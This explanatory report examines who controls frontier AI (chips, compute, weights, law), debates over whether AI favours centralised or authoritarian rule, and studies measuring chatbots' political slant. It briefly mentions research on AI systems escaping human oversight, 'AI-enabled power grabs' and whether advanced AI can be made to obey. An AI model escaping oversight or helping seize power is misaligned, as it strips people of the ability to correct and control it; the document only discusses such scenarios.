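# Political and Ideological Bias in the Debate over Who Should Control Advanced AI

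## What does it mean to ask who controls AI, and who controls it now?

Control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the power to decide how developers build AI systems, what those systems do and who may use them. At the end of 2026, a few companies, most of them American, hold a large part of that power, and governments hold a different part. This situation is the subject of two political disputes. One is about ideology, and asks whether AI will push societies toward particular beliefs or forms of government. The other is about concentration of control, where few people or organisations can settle these matters for everybody else. People on every side of both disputes complain of bias, but they mean quite different things by the word.

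Someone who asks who controls a company's AI chatbot may want to know who could switch it off or who decided how it answers a question about abortion, and these can be different people.

### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that can train them. A frontier model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, and often images or sound, and returns text. Its behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, software feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of writing, the model predicts the next fragment of each passage, and the software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text, from a legal brief to a computer program.

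A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor chatbot, because continuing a text is not the same as answering a question. Its developer therefore shapes how it answers in a further stage called post-training. The developer supplies examples of good replies and rewards the model for answers that human raters, other models or automatic checks score highly. This stage strongly affects the chatbot's tone, what it refuses to do and how it handles disputed subjects. Once the chatbot is on sale, the company can also place written instructions ahead of every conversation and rewrite them in minutes.

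Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, including by post-training them again to answer differently. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and sell only the models' answers.

Training takes so much arithmetic that developers need tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, wired together in data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the computing behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One site at New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use, has a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, capital costs of $35 billion and computing power of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, the field's common unit. One H100-equivalent is as much computing as a single Nvidia H100 chip can do on paper. Serving customers takes chips too.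 According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its 2025 computing for research and training and about half to answer its users, and it has committed roughly $50 billion to computing for 2026, about triple the year before. The imaginary chatbot company needs money on this scale, or a partner who has it, to reach the frontier.

### What "control" means

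Much of the literature on "loss of control" concerns AI systems that escape human oversight. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts by defining control itself as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. On this definition, control is always held by someone and at some level. For example, a chatbot company may decide exactly what its model says about taxes, and the owner of the data centre it leases has no say in that. But if the owner ends the lease, the company may be unable to run the model next month.

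Control of AI therefore has several layers: chips, computing power, model weights, instructions, access and law. A company or government that controls one layer can often obstruct work at the others without being able to do that work itself.

### Chips

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, an essay by Stead and Hobbs on how AI might let a small group disempower most people, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced semiconductors at around 90%. It puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. The 83% figure most likely comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of sales by designer and quarter, though this is an inference.

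Nvidia's share of the AI chip market depends on whether chips are counted by value or by computing power. Epoch AI values an Nvidia chip at the price the customer pays, but it has valued Google's own chips (TPUs) at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. Nvidia's price includes a large profit. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8%, which means it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of the goods. A share by value therefore makes Nvidia look bigger than a share by computing power would. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) allows a rough check. Google held computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total, and TPUs provided almost 4 million of that. TPUs alone therefore made up about a fifth of the world's total, which leaves at most about four-fifths for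 Nvidia and all other designers.

Nvidia still holds a commanding position, as reflected in its data centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the October quarter, 110% more than a year earlier.

### Computing power

The chips sit in data centres that belong mainly to five American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

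Stead and Hobbs make a stronger claim, that just three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), the text of a January address at the European Parliament, has a similar sentence, but its two-thirds refers to "cloud computing capability". The claim probably comes from the market analysts Synergy Research Group, whose *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported that the same three companies took 63% of enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2025. The 63% measures business spending on rented computing of every kind, including storage and ordinary websites, not AI chips. By the third quarter of 2026 the three companies' share had slipped to 61% (26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google), according to the Synergy data in Haranas's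 *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). For AI computing, the evidence supports the claim that five companies own about 71%.

Ownership is not use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on, as the table of Epoch AI's estimates shows.

| Developer | Computing in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
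| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

Some companies that supply computing to AI developers also compete with them. Google rents computing to Anthropic while its own laboratory competes with Anthropic, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI owns. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used under half. Much of the rest goes to other cloud customers and, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, to uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on Meta's and Google's services.

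These shares go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the new capacity that companies add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Paying for it may also bring in new parties. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the five big owners' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would require them to draw on savings or outside investors.

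### Weights, instructions and access

A developer that keeps its model's weights closed decides who may use the model, at what price and for how long. Most customers use such a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. This makes them dependent on the developer. According to Brookings, when OpenAI changed the versions of GPT-3.5 that it offered through its API, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also control some of this access, since they sell other developers' models through their clouds.

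Closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to research from MIT and Georgia Tech that Brookings cites. Brookings attributes this to lock-in, the cost of switching once a business has built on one supplier's model. The percentages don't show whether lock-in is the cause, because buyers may simply think closed models are better.

Whoever controls a model's weights mostly controls its instructions. The developer of a closed model does the post-training and writes the standing instructions, and a business that builds on the model can usually add its own instructions within limits the developer sets. Anyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model can change both the post-training and the standing instructions, and the original developer cannot recall the copies.

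The main place to find those copies is Hugging Face, a website where 18 million users share more than 3 million models. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion. Nvidia's co-founder Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia chips to use it. In October, Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relayed a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. The sale has not gone through. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027.

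### Law

Governments can intervene at every layer described above, at least in principle. They can block a merger, refuse a permit for a data centre or forbid the export of a chip. When the United States tightened its export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, official Nvidia exports to China paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power.

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, contrasts these state powers with what companies still decide for themselves: what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. International rules have done little to change that division. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations count in which the seven G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred other countries had joined none. The essay reviews a book on global AI governance that uses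 the word "we" more than 400 times, and Chesterman objects that "we" hides the different powers and incentives of states, international bodies and companies. The same objection applies to much of the writing about who should control AI.

### Three meanings of "bias"

A critic who calls the imaginary chatbot company biased may mean political slant, a consistent lean in a model's answers toward one side of a political dispute. Researchers can test for slant by asking the chatbot many questions about rent control, immigration or policing and comparing its answers with some standard of balance. People can dispute the choice of standard, but the evidence is what the chatbot writes.

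A critic may instead be claiming a structural effect, that AI makes one kind of political order easier to run regardless of how the models answer questions. If a ministry uses a company's model to read every citizen's messages for very little money, the model may strengthen central authority even though its answers about politics are even-handed. Detecting this effect requires evidence about institutions, such as how governments use the technology and what they could not do before they had it, because test questions only measure the model's answers.

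The complaint may instead be about the interests and worldviews of the people who argue. The company's lobbyists may favour a licensing law because their employer can afford to comply with it and a small competitor cannot. The shareholders who fund safety research may sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also stand to profit from rules based on that belief. The evidence for this kind of bias is payments, jobs and past positions. It has no direct bearing on the chatbot, which could lean left or right because of the text it learned from, without anyone at the company intending it.

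Showing that a speaker has an interest in the outcome does not refute their argument. Suppose a company's lobbyists argue for a law requiring outside experts to test powerful models before release, because an untested model might help criminals break into computer networks. A critic answers that the law would suit the company. Both statements can be true. Whether testing would prevent break-ins depends on the tests, the models and the criminals, no matter who makes the argument.

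A speaker's interests matter more when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something, such as internal results that outsiders can't see, a selection of facts, or a promise. In those cases, a financial stake, a reputation, a research grant or a strong ideological commitment is a good reason to look for an independent check. Critics of AI companies have such interests too, as do suppliers of data. Epoch AI, for example, sells advisory services and advertises that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust it, but it also publishes its methods and error ranges, so readers can examine its estimates themselves.

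Huang's announcement contains both an argument and a promise. He argues that open-weight models spread AI leadership across more companies and institutions. Nvidia would profit if that happened, since more organisations running models means more customers for its chips, but anyone can assess the argument without trusting Nvidia. He also promises that Nvidia will keep Hugging Face neutral. Nobody can verify that before the sale, so Nvidia's interest is a fair reason for the Justice Department to ask questions.

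## Does AI make some political systems easier to run than others?

The idea that a technology can have a structural effect on politics is older than modern AI. The political theorist Langdon Winner gave the best-known account in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* He argued that people sometimes build a thing to settle a dispute. His example was the low bridges on Long Island, which he said the planner Robert Moses built to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who had no cars. Historians have since challenged that story. Winner also argued that some technologies favor or require certain political arrangements, no matter who builds them. An atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command because nobody can safely share out the power to set one off. Solar panels may favor an arrangement without requiring it. Their supporters thought they suited local control,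 but a national utility can own them too.

Claims about AI usually resemble the claim about solar panels. To support such a claim, one would have to show that AI helps dictators more than it helps elected governments, or that it helps governments of every kind against their own citizens. Showing that dictators find AI useful is not enough, since they also find telephones useful. AI might also favour some other group. The philosopher Dan Williams, for example, thinks chatbots are technocratising, meaning that they move influence over public opinion back toward experts. The more common claim is that AI favours whoever holds power at the centre.

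### Thiel's remark that AI is communist

The shortest version of the argument is the investor Peter Thiel's line, "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist." He had said it by 31 January 2018, when he debated Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018) quotes the line, which came after the moderator asked about authoritarian regimes that use technology to restrict freedom. Crypto means cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin, whose users keep the record of payments on many computers instead of in one bank. The technology site CTOvision has a fuller wording, in which Thiel first called crypto decentralising and AI centralising, then offered the political labels as a more ideological way to say so. The psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones dated the remark to 2019 in a 2020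 essay on TechCentral, but Thiel was repeating it by then.

In a 2019 speech quoted by Boing Boing (2019), Thiel compared AI, big data and central databases to the all-seeing eye of Sauron in *The Lord of the Rings*. He gave his reasons in another talk, published by Mind Matters (2021), saying that the computer knows more about you than you know about yourself, and that communist China loves AI and dislikes crypto. In the same talk he also pointed to the centralisation of computing, though he allowed that the trend might reverse toward decentralisation and privacy.

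Thiel's reasons support calling AI "centralising" more than calling it "communist". Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, but they are private companies with shareholders. The Chinese government's enthusiasm for AI shows what its leaders expect from it, and they could be wrong. Thiel has interests on both sides. His venture fund had reportedly bought bitcoin, but he also founded Palantir. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, a critical opinion essay in Georgetown Security Studies Review, lists Palantir's software among the tools that can combine government and commercial data on a target.

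McCarthy-Jones took Thiel's point about self-knowledge further. Liberal societies let people run their own lives partly because each person is thought to know best what he or she wants. A government with good enough predictions could deny this and claim to coerce people for their own good. This argument is about how rulers might justify their power, not whether AI gives them more of it. Also, a government that can predict what someone will buy or watch doesn't necessarily know what is good for them.

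### Harari and the knowledge problem

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions across many people and institutions, while a dictatorship collects them in one place. With 20th-century technology, no central office could process all that information fast enough to decide well, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet economy fell far behind the American one. AI could remove this limit and even give dictatorships the advantage, because machine learning improves with more data. A government that ignored privacy and pooled the records of a billion people would get better algorithms than one with partial records on a million.

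The economist Friedrich Hayek had given a related account of central planning in 1945, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that nobody has all the facts about what people want and what factories can make, because those facts are scattered among millions of people. A shipper, for example, knows which steamer is about to leave half empty. Hayek's opponents wrote as if somebody already had these facts and only had to calculate the best plan. Prices let people act on what they know without reporting it to anyone. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and firms that use tin cut back without having to learn whether a mine closed or another industry found a new use for the metal.

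AI helps with part of Hayek's problem. It can process far more information than a Soviet ministry could, and phones, cameras and payment systems record a great deal that planners never saw. But better reasoning does not supply facts that nobody recorded. Some knowledge appears only when people choose between real alternatives at real prices, and people often have reasons to hide what they know. A factory manager who wants an easy production target will understate capacity to a computer as readily as to an official. A model trained on the messages of frightened citizens will mostly learn what they think is safe to write.

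Developers train statistical models to do well on average, which makes them less accurate in rare situations and for small groups who appear little in the data, according to a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that is sceptical of sweeping predictions such as Harari's. A model may give no warning when it reaches such a case. This adds a difficulty, because much of the local knowledge that Hayek had in mind concerns these cases. But the essay also notes that markets and bureaucracies discard most of the detail too, since a price or a census table is a drastic simplification. AI could therefore help a planning ministry even if it fell well short of Hayek's standard. For the balance to shift as Harari expects, it would have to help the ministry more than it helps private firms in a market.

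Keeping order takes less knowledge than running an economy. Harari describes a Palestinian labourer who in October 2017 posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning". Facebook's translation software misread the Arabic as "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him, then released him when they found the mistake. The labourer suffered most of the harm from the error. A ruler who wants people to be afraid may likewise lose little from a wrongful arrest, whereas a planner who acts on bad data wastes resources. Errors are therefore a better objection to AI-run planning than to AI-run repression. Israel holds competitive elections, however, and Harari counts several democracies among the builders of mass surveillance.

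### Why rulers came to share power

Harari suspects that people who lose their economic value will lose their political power too. Moritz von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams* (2026) develops this idea through a review of historical research. It argues that elites shared power because they needed things that only a willing population could provide. They accepted taxes and redistribution in exchange for soldiers, skilled workers and growth. If machines can provide these instead, elites have less reason to share power.

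**Mass armies.** For much of modern history, winning a war took large armies of citizens, and rulers could raise these armies more easily if they extended political rights to the men who served. Rulers also needed taxes to fund wars, and taxpayers asked for votes in return. Von Knebel notes that most universal suffrage laws in Europe were passed around the time of major wars. Drones and autonomous weapons would reduce the need for soldiers, though he doubts they will replace people entirely in the near term. Governments would also still need taxes.

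Conscription and the right to vote are historically linked, but only loosely. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime and without conscripting them. Britain and the United States ended conscription in the 1960s and 1970s, and the men they no longer called up kept the vote. Democracy may therefore survive the loss of a condition that helped to create it.

**Educated workers.** By the late 19th century, employers in Britain and the United States depended on a well-educated workforce. On this account, that dependence made mass schooling attractive to those in power and gave workers more bargaining strength. Von Knebel himself concedes that a single factory owner had little reason to support education, because it pays off over decades and benefits the whole economy. India is also difficult for this account to explain, because it adopted universal suffrage in 1950, when fewer than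 one adult in four could read.

But automation threatens this link most directly. A strike works because it stops production, and production won't stop if software does the work. Von Knebel grants that countries still compete for the engineers who build AI, but those engineers are a small part of any population.

**Growth and equality.** Following the political scientist Carles Boix, von Knebel argues that elites accept democracy more easily when the gap between rich and poor is narrow and the rich can move their capital abroad. Voters then demand less redistribution, and the risk of capital leaving limits how much they can tax. Elites in oil states have more reason to resist democracy because oil fields cannot be moved. AI should bring growth, but it might concentrate wealth in computing and data. Those assets may have the same political effect as oil, since a data centre with a capacity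 of more than a gigawatt is hard to move.

This is the most disputed link. Von Knebel calls the evidence on AI and inequality inconclusive, and cites an OECD report that found no effect on inequality between occupations and a decrease within them. The effect of inequality on democracy is also uncertain. The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels have argued that rising inequality often came before democracy, because newly rich groups wanted protection from the state.

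Von Knebel also gives fear of revolt a minor role. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Von Knebel's method may understate this fear, because he sets aside revolutions and studies changes that rulers led. Even in one of those cases, the British prime minister Earl Grey, whom he quotes, said he backed electoral reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". This matters for the forecast because, if elites conceded votes largely to avoid an uprising, cheap surveillance and automated policing remove a major reason for the concession.

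### What automation would change

Von Knebel separately explains why democracies last by comparing their record with that of dictatorships. He cites an estimate that countries become about 20% richer per person after democratising. Democracies have also won a disproportionate share of their wars, perhaps because they choose them more carefully. A study of 132 countries found that democracies innovate more, but other studies found no link. Democracies also have better information and make better decisions, and von Knebel thinks this is the advantage automation is most likely to erase. He relies here on Harari's argument about central data processing, so Hayek's objections apply to his argument too.

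AI could lead to dictatorship by an economic or a military route. In the economic route, inequality makes redistribution more expensive for elites just as they stop needing workers. They block redistribution, inequality grows further, and they come to see elections as a burden with no benefit. The state might still provide enough services to stay popular, as the Gulf monarchies do. In the military route, leaders no longer need citizens to fight and can put down revolts easily. AI safety researchers study both slow losses of human influence, which they call "gradual disempowerment", and sudden seizures of power, which they call "AI-enabled power grabs".

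Several old reasons for sharing power could weaken if automation goes far enough, but the argument does not explain how a modern elite would take back votes that citizens already have, against resistance from courts, parties and voters. Von Knebel acknowledges that democracy is too recent, with too few cases, to support firm generalisations.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The claim that AI makes repression more effective is easier to test. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether Chinese local governments buy facial recognition because of unrest, and whether the technology works. They counted 9,267 protests, public demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 in a database of events drawn from news reports. They then searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition firms. Police and other public security agencies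 had signed 28,023 of the contracts with these firms. One police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

Unrest led police to buy more AI. When a prefecture's unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity varies), its police AI contracts rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. A third factor, such as a local boom, might drive both, so the economists isolated the part of unrest due to the weather, which can keep people at home on a day when protests break out elsewhere. The estimate then rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

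Finding out whether the systems work is harder, because police buy them where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how prefectures with more and less police AI responded to weather that usually brings unrest. Leaving out the controls, their model is:

unrest = b₁ × AI + b₂ × weather + b₃ × (weather × AI)

"AI" is the stock of police AI systems from earlier quarters, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. In the basic version, b₂ is about 0.92 and b₃ is about −0.23. At an average level of police AI, then, a one-unit worsening in the weather raises unrest by about 0.92 units. With one more unit of AI, the increase is about 0.69 units, a quarter smaller. Adding surveillance cameras to the AI cuts the weather's effect on unrest by at least half, while cameras alone make no difference.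 The coefficient b₁ is close to zero, so extra AI hardly changes unrest in average conditions.

The estimate is imprecise. With the full set of controls, the published standard errors imply a 95% interval from almost no reduction to a reduction of a little over half. The checks on the estimate are fairly good. Facial recognition in public hospitals, schools and banks had no comparable effect, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect better government in places that buy AI. The results are also similar for protests, demands and threats. Because these differ in political sensitivity, the similarity suggests that the result doesn't come from censorship keeping protests out of the news database. Still, the systems weren't assigned at random, so some other change in the prefectures that bought them could explain part of the result.

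The study also gives von Knebel's argument some support. A year after police departments bought AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Local rulers could evidently keep order with fewer patrols, though they still needed cameras, analysts and a steady supply of contracts.

The police contracts also led firms to develop more software. Two years after winning a first police contract that followed unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%, and some of the extra products were for commercial customers. Dictatorships have often held back innovation, because people with new wealth or ideas threaten the ruler and the ruler can seize what they build. In Chinese facial recognition, however, police spending on repression funded innovation. Beraja and colleagues compare this with US military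 research, which led to the internet, so state demand can drive innovation in a democracy too.

This evidence is limited because it covers only one country and one technology. Facial recognition from before 2021 identifies faces, so its effects are weak evidence about models that read messages or write propaganda. Suppressing some protests is also different from keeping a regime in power, and the economists say explicitly that they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Above all, a study of China alone cannot show whether AI helps a dictatorship more than it helps a democracy.

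### The same tools under different governments

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and their political institutions deteriorated at around the same time. Mature democracies did not buy more in years of unrest, and their electoral institutions did not deteriorate when they imported the technology from China.

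Autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI", as the paper states, only relative to their trade in other advanced technologies. Strong democracies signed more deals, an average of 18.2 each compared with 8.5 for the other countries. The two groups differ in what happens after they buy, which fits the view that institutions determine how a technology is used. This doesn't prove that the imports did any damage in autocracies and weak democracies, because a government that is already cracking down may buy cameras and weaken the courts as parts of one plan.

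Elections and courts do not prevent every abuse. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, Israel's Lavender system and a policing platform in China. They found that pooled administrative data, gaps in regulation and human checks that staff ignored enabled authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations. They had expected these features to differ sharply between regimes. Centralised systems under security agencies often escaped formal oversight, but so did fragmented systems, because responsibility was split among so many parties that nobody was accountable for the result. This complicates Thiel's equation of centralisation with danger. However, the researchers deliberately chose systems for surveillance and predictive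 policing, so their six cases cannot show how common such abuses are, or whether they do equal harm under each kind of government.

If von Knebel is right, courts and parliaments survive partly because elites need the public. AI could reduce that need and so weaken the institutions that are supposed to restrain it. Both this view and the claim that institutions decide the outcome fit the evidence so far, because no country has automated enough of its economy or army to test them. They make different predictions about rich democracies that automate heavily. If institutions can survive even when elites don't need the public, those countries should stay democratic as their governments come to depend less on workers and soldiers.

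*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will leave authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rule partly through fear and loyalty, which software does not feel. If machines also displace workers, the regime faces a growing number of idle and resentful citizens. This forecast conflicts with Harari's expectation that AI "will probably always obey its human masters". The disagreement depends on whether developers can make advanced AI obey. If they can, a dictator gains servants who, unlike soldiers and police officers, never desert. Otherwise, democracies have the same problem, and it is hard to see why only authoritarian states would become less secure.

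### Can technology spread power instead?

Harari mentioned blockchain, the shared record-keeping behind cryptocurrencies, as a possible counterweight to centralised power, but thought it was too early to judge. He also recalled that early enthusiasts had expected the internet to free people from central authority. Open-weight models are a more direct answer to Thiel, since anyone with suitable hardware can run them without a company's permission. A newspaper could use such a model to search leaked records, and an opposition party could use it to draft policy without a large staff. But a police force can download the same model to read citizens' messages. Open weights make AI available to powerful and weak groups alike, and they do not change who owns the chips and data centres.

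Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, has made the fullest case for steering technology toward decentralisation. In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "d/acc", in which "d" stands mainly for defensive and decentralised and "acc" for acceleration. Buterin argues that when attacking is easy, people turn to a strong ruler for protection or a strong ruler conquers them, whereas easy defence lets small communities stay independent, as the Swiss did behind their mountains. He therefore wants society to speed up technologies that make defence easier, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else. He also praised Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users with differing views add corrections to misleading posts.

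Buterin takes Winner's question seriously, and his proposal treats the politics of technology as something people can choose. He has a stake in the answer, since Ethereum is among the technologies he favours, but his argument about attack and defence does not depend on trusting him. The main difficulty is deciding which technologies favour attack and which favour defence. A tool that finds weaknesses in software helps whoever uses it first, and encryption that protects a dissident also protects a corrupt official. Markets may also underfund defences such as clean air, because people benefit whether or not they pay.

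Defence might also come too slowly if AI advances very quickly. To address this, Buterin suggested in a follow-up essay in January 2025 that AI's users and developers be made legally liable and, if that proved too weak, that there be a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running. This would give those bodies more control over AI than any government has today.

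## Do today's AI models lean to one political side?

Most published tests place the leading AI models somewhat to the left of the American political centre. The size of the lean depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and some tests find very little. The newest models in these tests came out in the first half of 2026, so the results may not hold for later models.

Researchers measure a model's political slant in four main ways. They give it a political questionnaire, compare its positions with those of real parties, ask people to judge its answers, or ask it to help opposing political sides with the same task and compare the responses.

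### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements, such as that it is foolish to be proud of your country of birth because nobody chooses it. The quiz-taker has to agree or disagree with each one, and the website turns the answers into an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian. Running the quiz on a model costs little, and models are easy to compare because they all get the same questions.

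Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three quizzes of this kind, ten times each. In their table of scores, 25 of the 26 models (96.2%) landed in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, with Cohere's Command R just outside it. They report the share as 96.3%, which matches 26 out of 27 models but no whole number out of 26.

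The word "libertarian" is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. SapplyValues, another of the three quizzes, scores attitudes to authority separately from cultural attitudes, and 21 of the 26 models scored as authoritarian on it, most of them only slightly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most libertarian model on the Political Compass but mildly authoritarian on SapplyValues. Across all the models, the Compass's social score had almost no correlation with the SapplyValues authority score (0.05) and a fairly strong one with cultural progressivism (−0.64). Progressive views on culture seem to count as a dislike of authority on the Compass. The quizzes also gave different economic results for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which scored slightly left of centre on one and slightly right on another.

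Each model answered much the same way every time it took a quiz, which shows that its answers were stable when the wording stayed the same. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, varied the wording and collected 88,110 responses from 11 models. Their measures of slant were often unstable, and they found that the Political Compass exaggerated the slant of some models, such as GPT-3.5.

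A questionnaire can show which side a model picks when it has to choose, but not what it does when someone asks for help with a school essay. Sakhawat and colleagues also had their models rate the slant of about 1,000 news articles, and a model's economic score on the questionnaire explained less than 1% of the variation in its errors on economic news.

### Parties and parliaments

Comparing a model with real parties measures it against a country's actual politics instead of a quiz's idea of the centre. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) compared models' votes on real parliamentary motions with the votes parties cast. They used 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian motions and 2,480 Spanish motions. The leading models were left-leaning or centrist in all three countries and showed a clear bias against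 right-wing conservative parties.

This method can show which parties a model resembles, and on which issues, but not why, because parties sometimes vote for tactical reasons that don't appear in the motion the model reads. The choice of motions also affects the result. If a model tends to approve whatever it reads, it will resemble the parties that vote yes on them most often.

A Swedish study suggests that AI models do tend to support whatever proposal they are asked to write about. Before Sweden's election in September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models to write speeches, opinion pieces and social media posts about 107 proposals, and collected 148,302 texts. When the request didn't specify a side, none of the models wrote mostly against any of the proposals. On average, the models other than Grok supported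 both introducing a third legal gender and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, which would move policy in opposite directions. The wording of the requests may partly explain this, since the paper's example of a neutral request is for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

To compare models with parties, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score each text from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). A model's position on an issue is its average score. On the third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against:

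(2 × 11 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 25 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) ÷ 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok was also more supportive of deporting dual citizens, banning burqas in public and giving teenagers life sentences.

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. "It is not possible to say that the models support any party," Bruinsma said in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

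The "middle ground" in that headline is ambiguous because the study's measure does not clearly distinguish a centrist model from one that avoids taking sides. The study scored every party at −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each issue, so a model that scored zero on everything would have an average distance of between 1 and 2 from every party, and would appear closest to whichever party held the mildest positions. All the distances in the study fall in that range, from 1.45 to 1.92. OpenAI's model avoided taking sides on 77 of the 107 proposals.

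### Judgments by users

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, measured political slant in AI models by asking Americans to judge it. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 people, who made 180,126 judgments. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics.

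Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, breaks the results down by company. Readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. They saw the second-strongest slant in xAI's models, despite the company's promises of unbiased output. On average, readers could not distinguish Google's and DeepSeek's models from neutral, which seems inconsistent with one summary of the study that describes every model as left-leaning.

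The researchers then told the models to be neutral. Readers saw less slant in the new answers, on average, and were more willing to use the models that wrote them. On the death penalty, an Alibaba model had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A Google model told to be neutral gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided. The neutral answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often.

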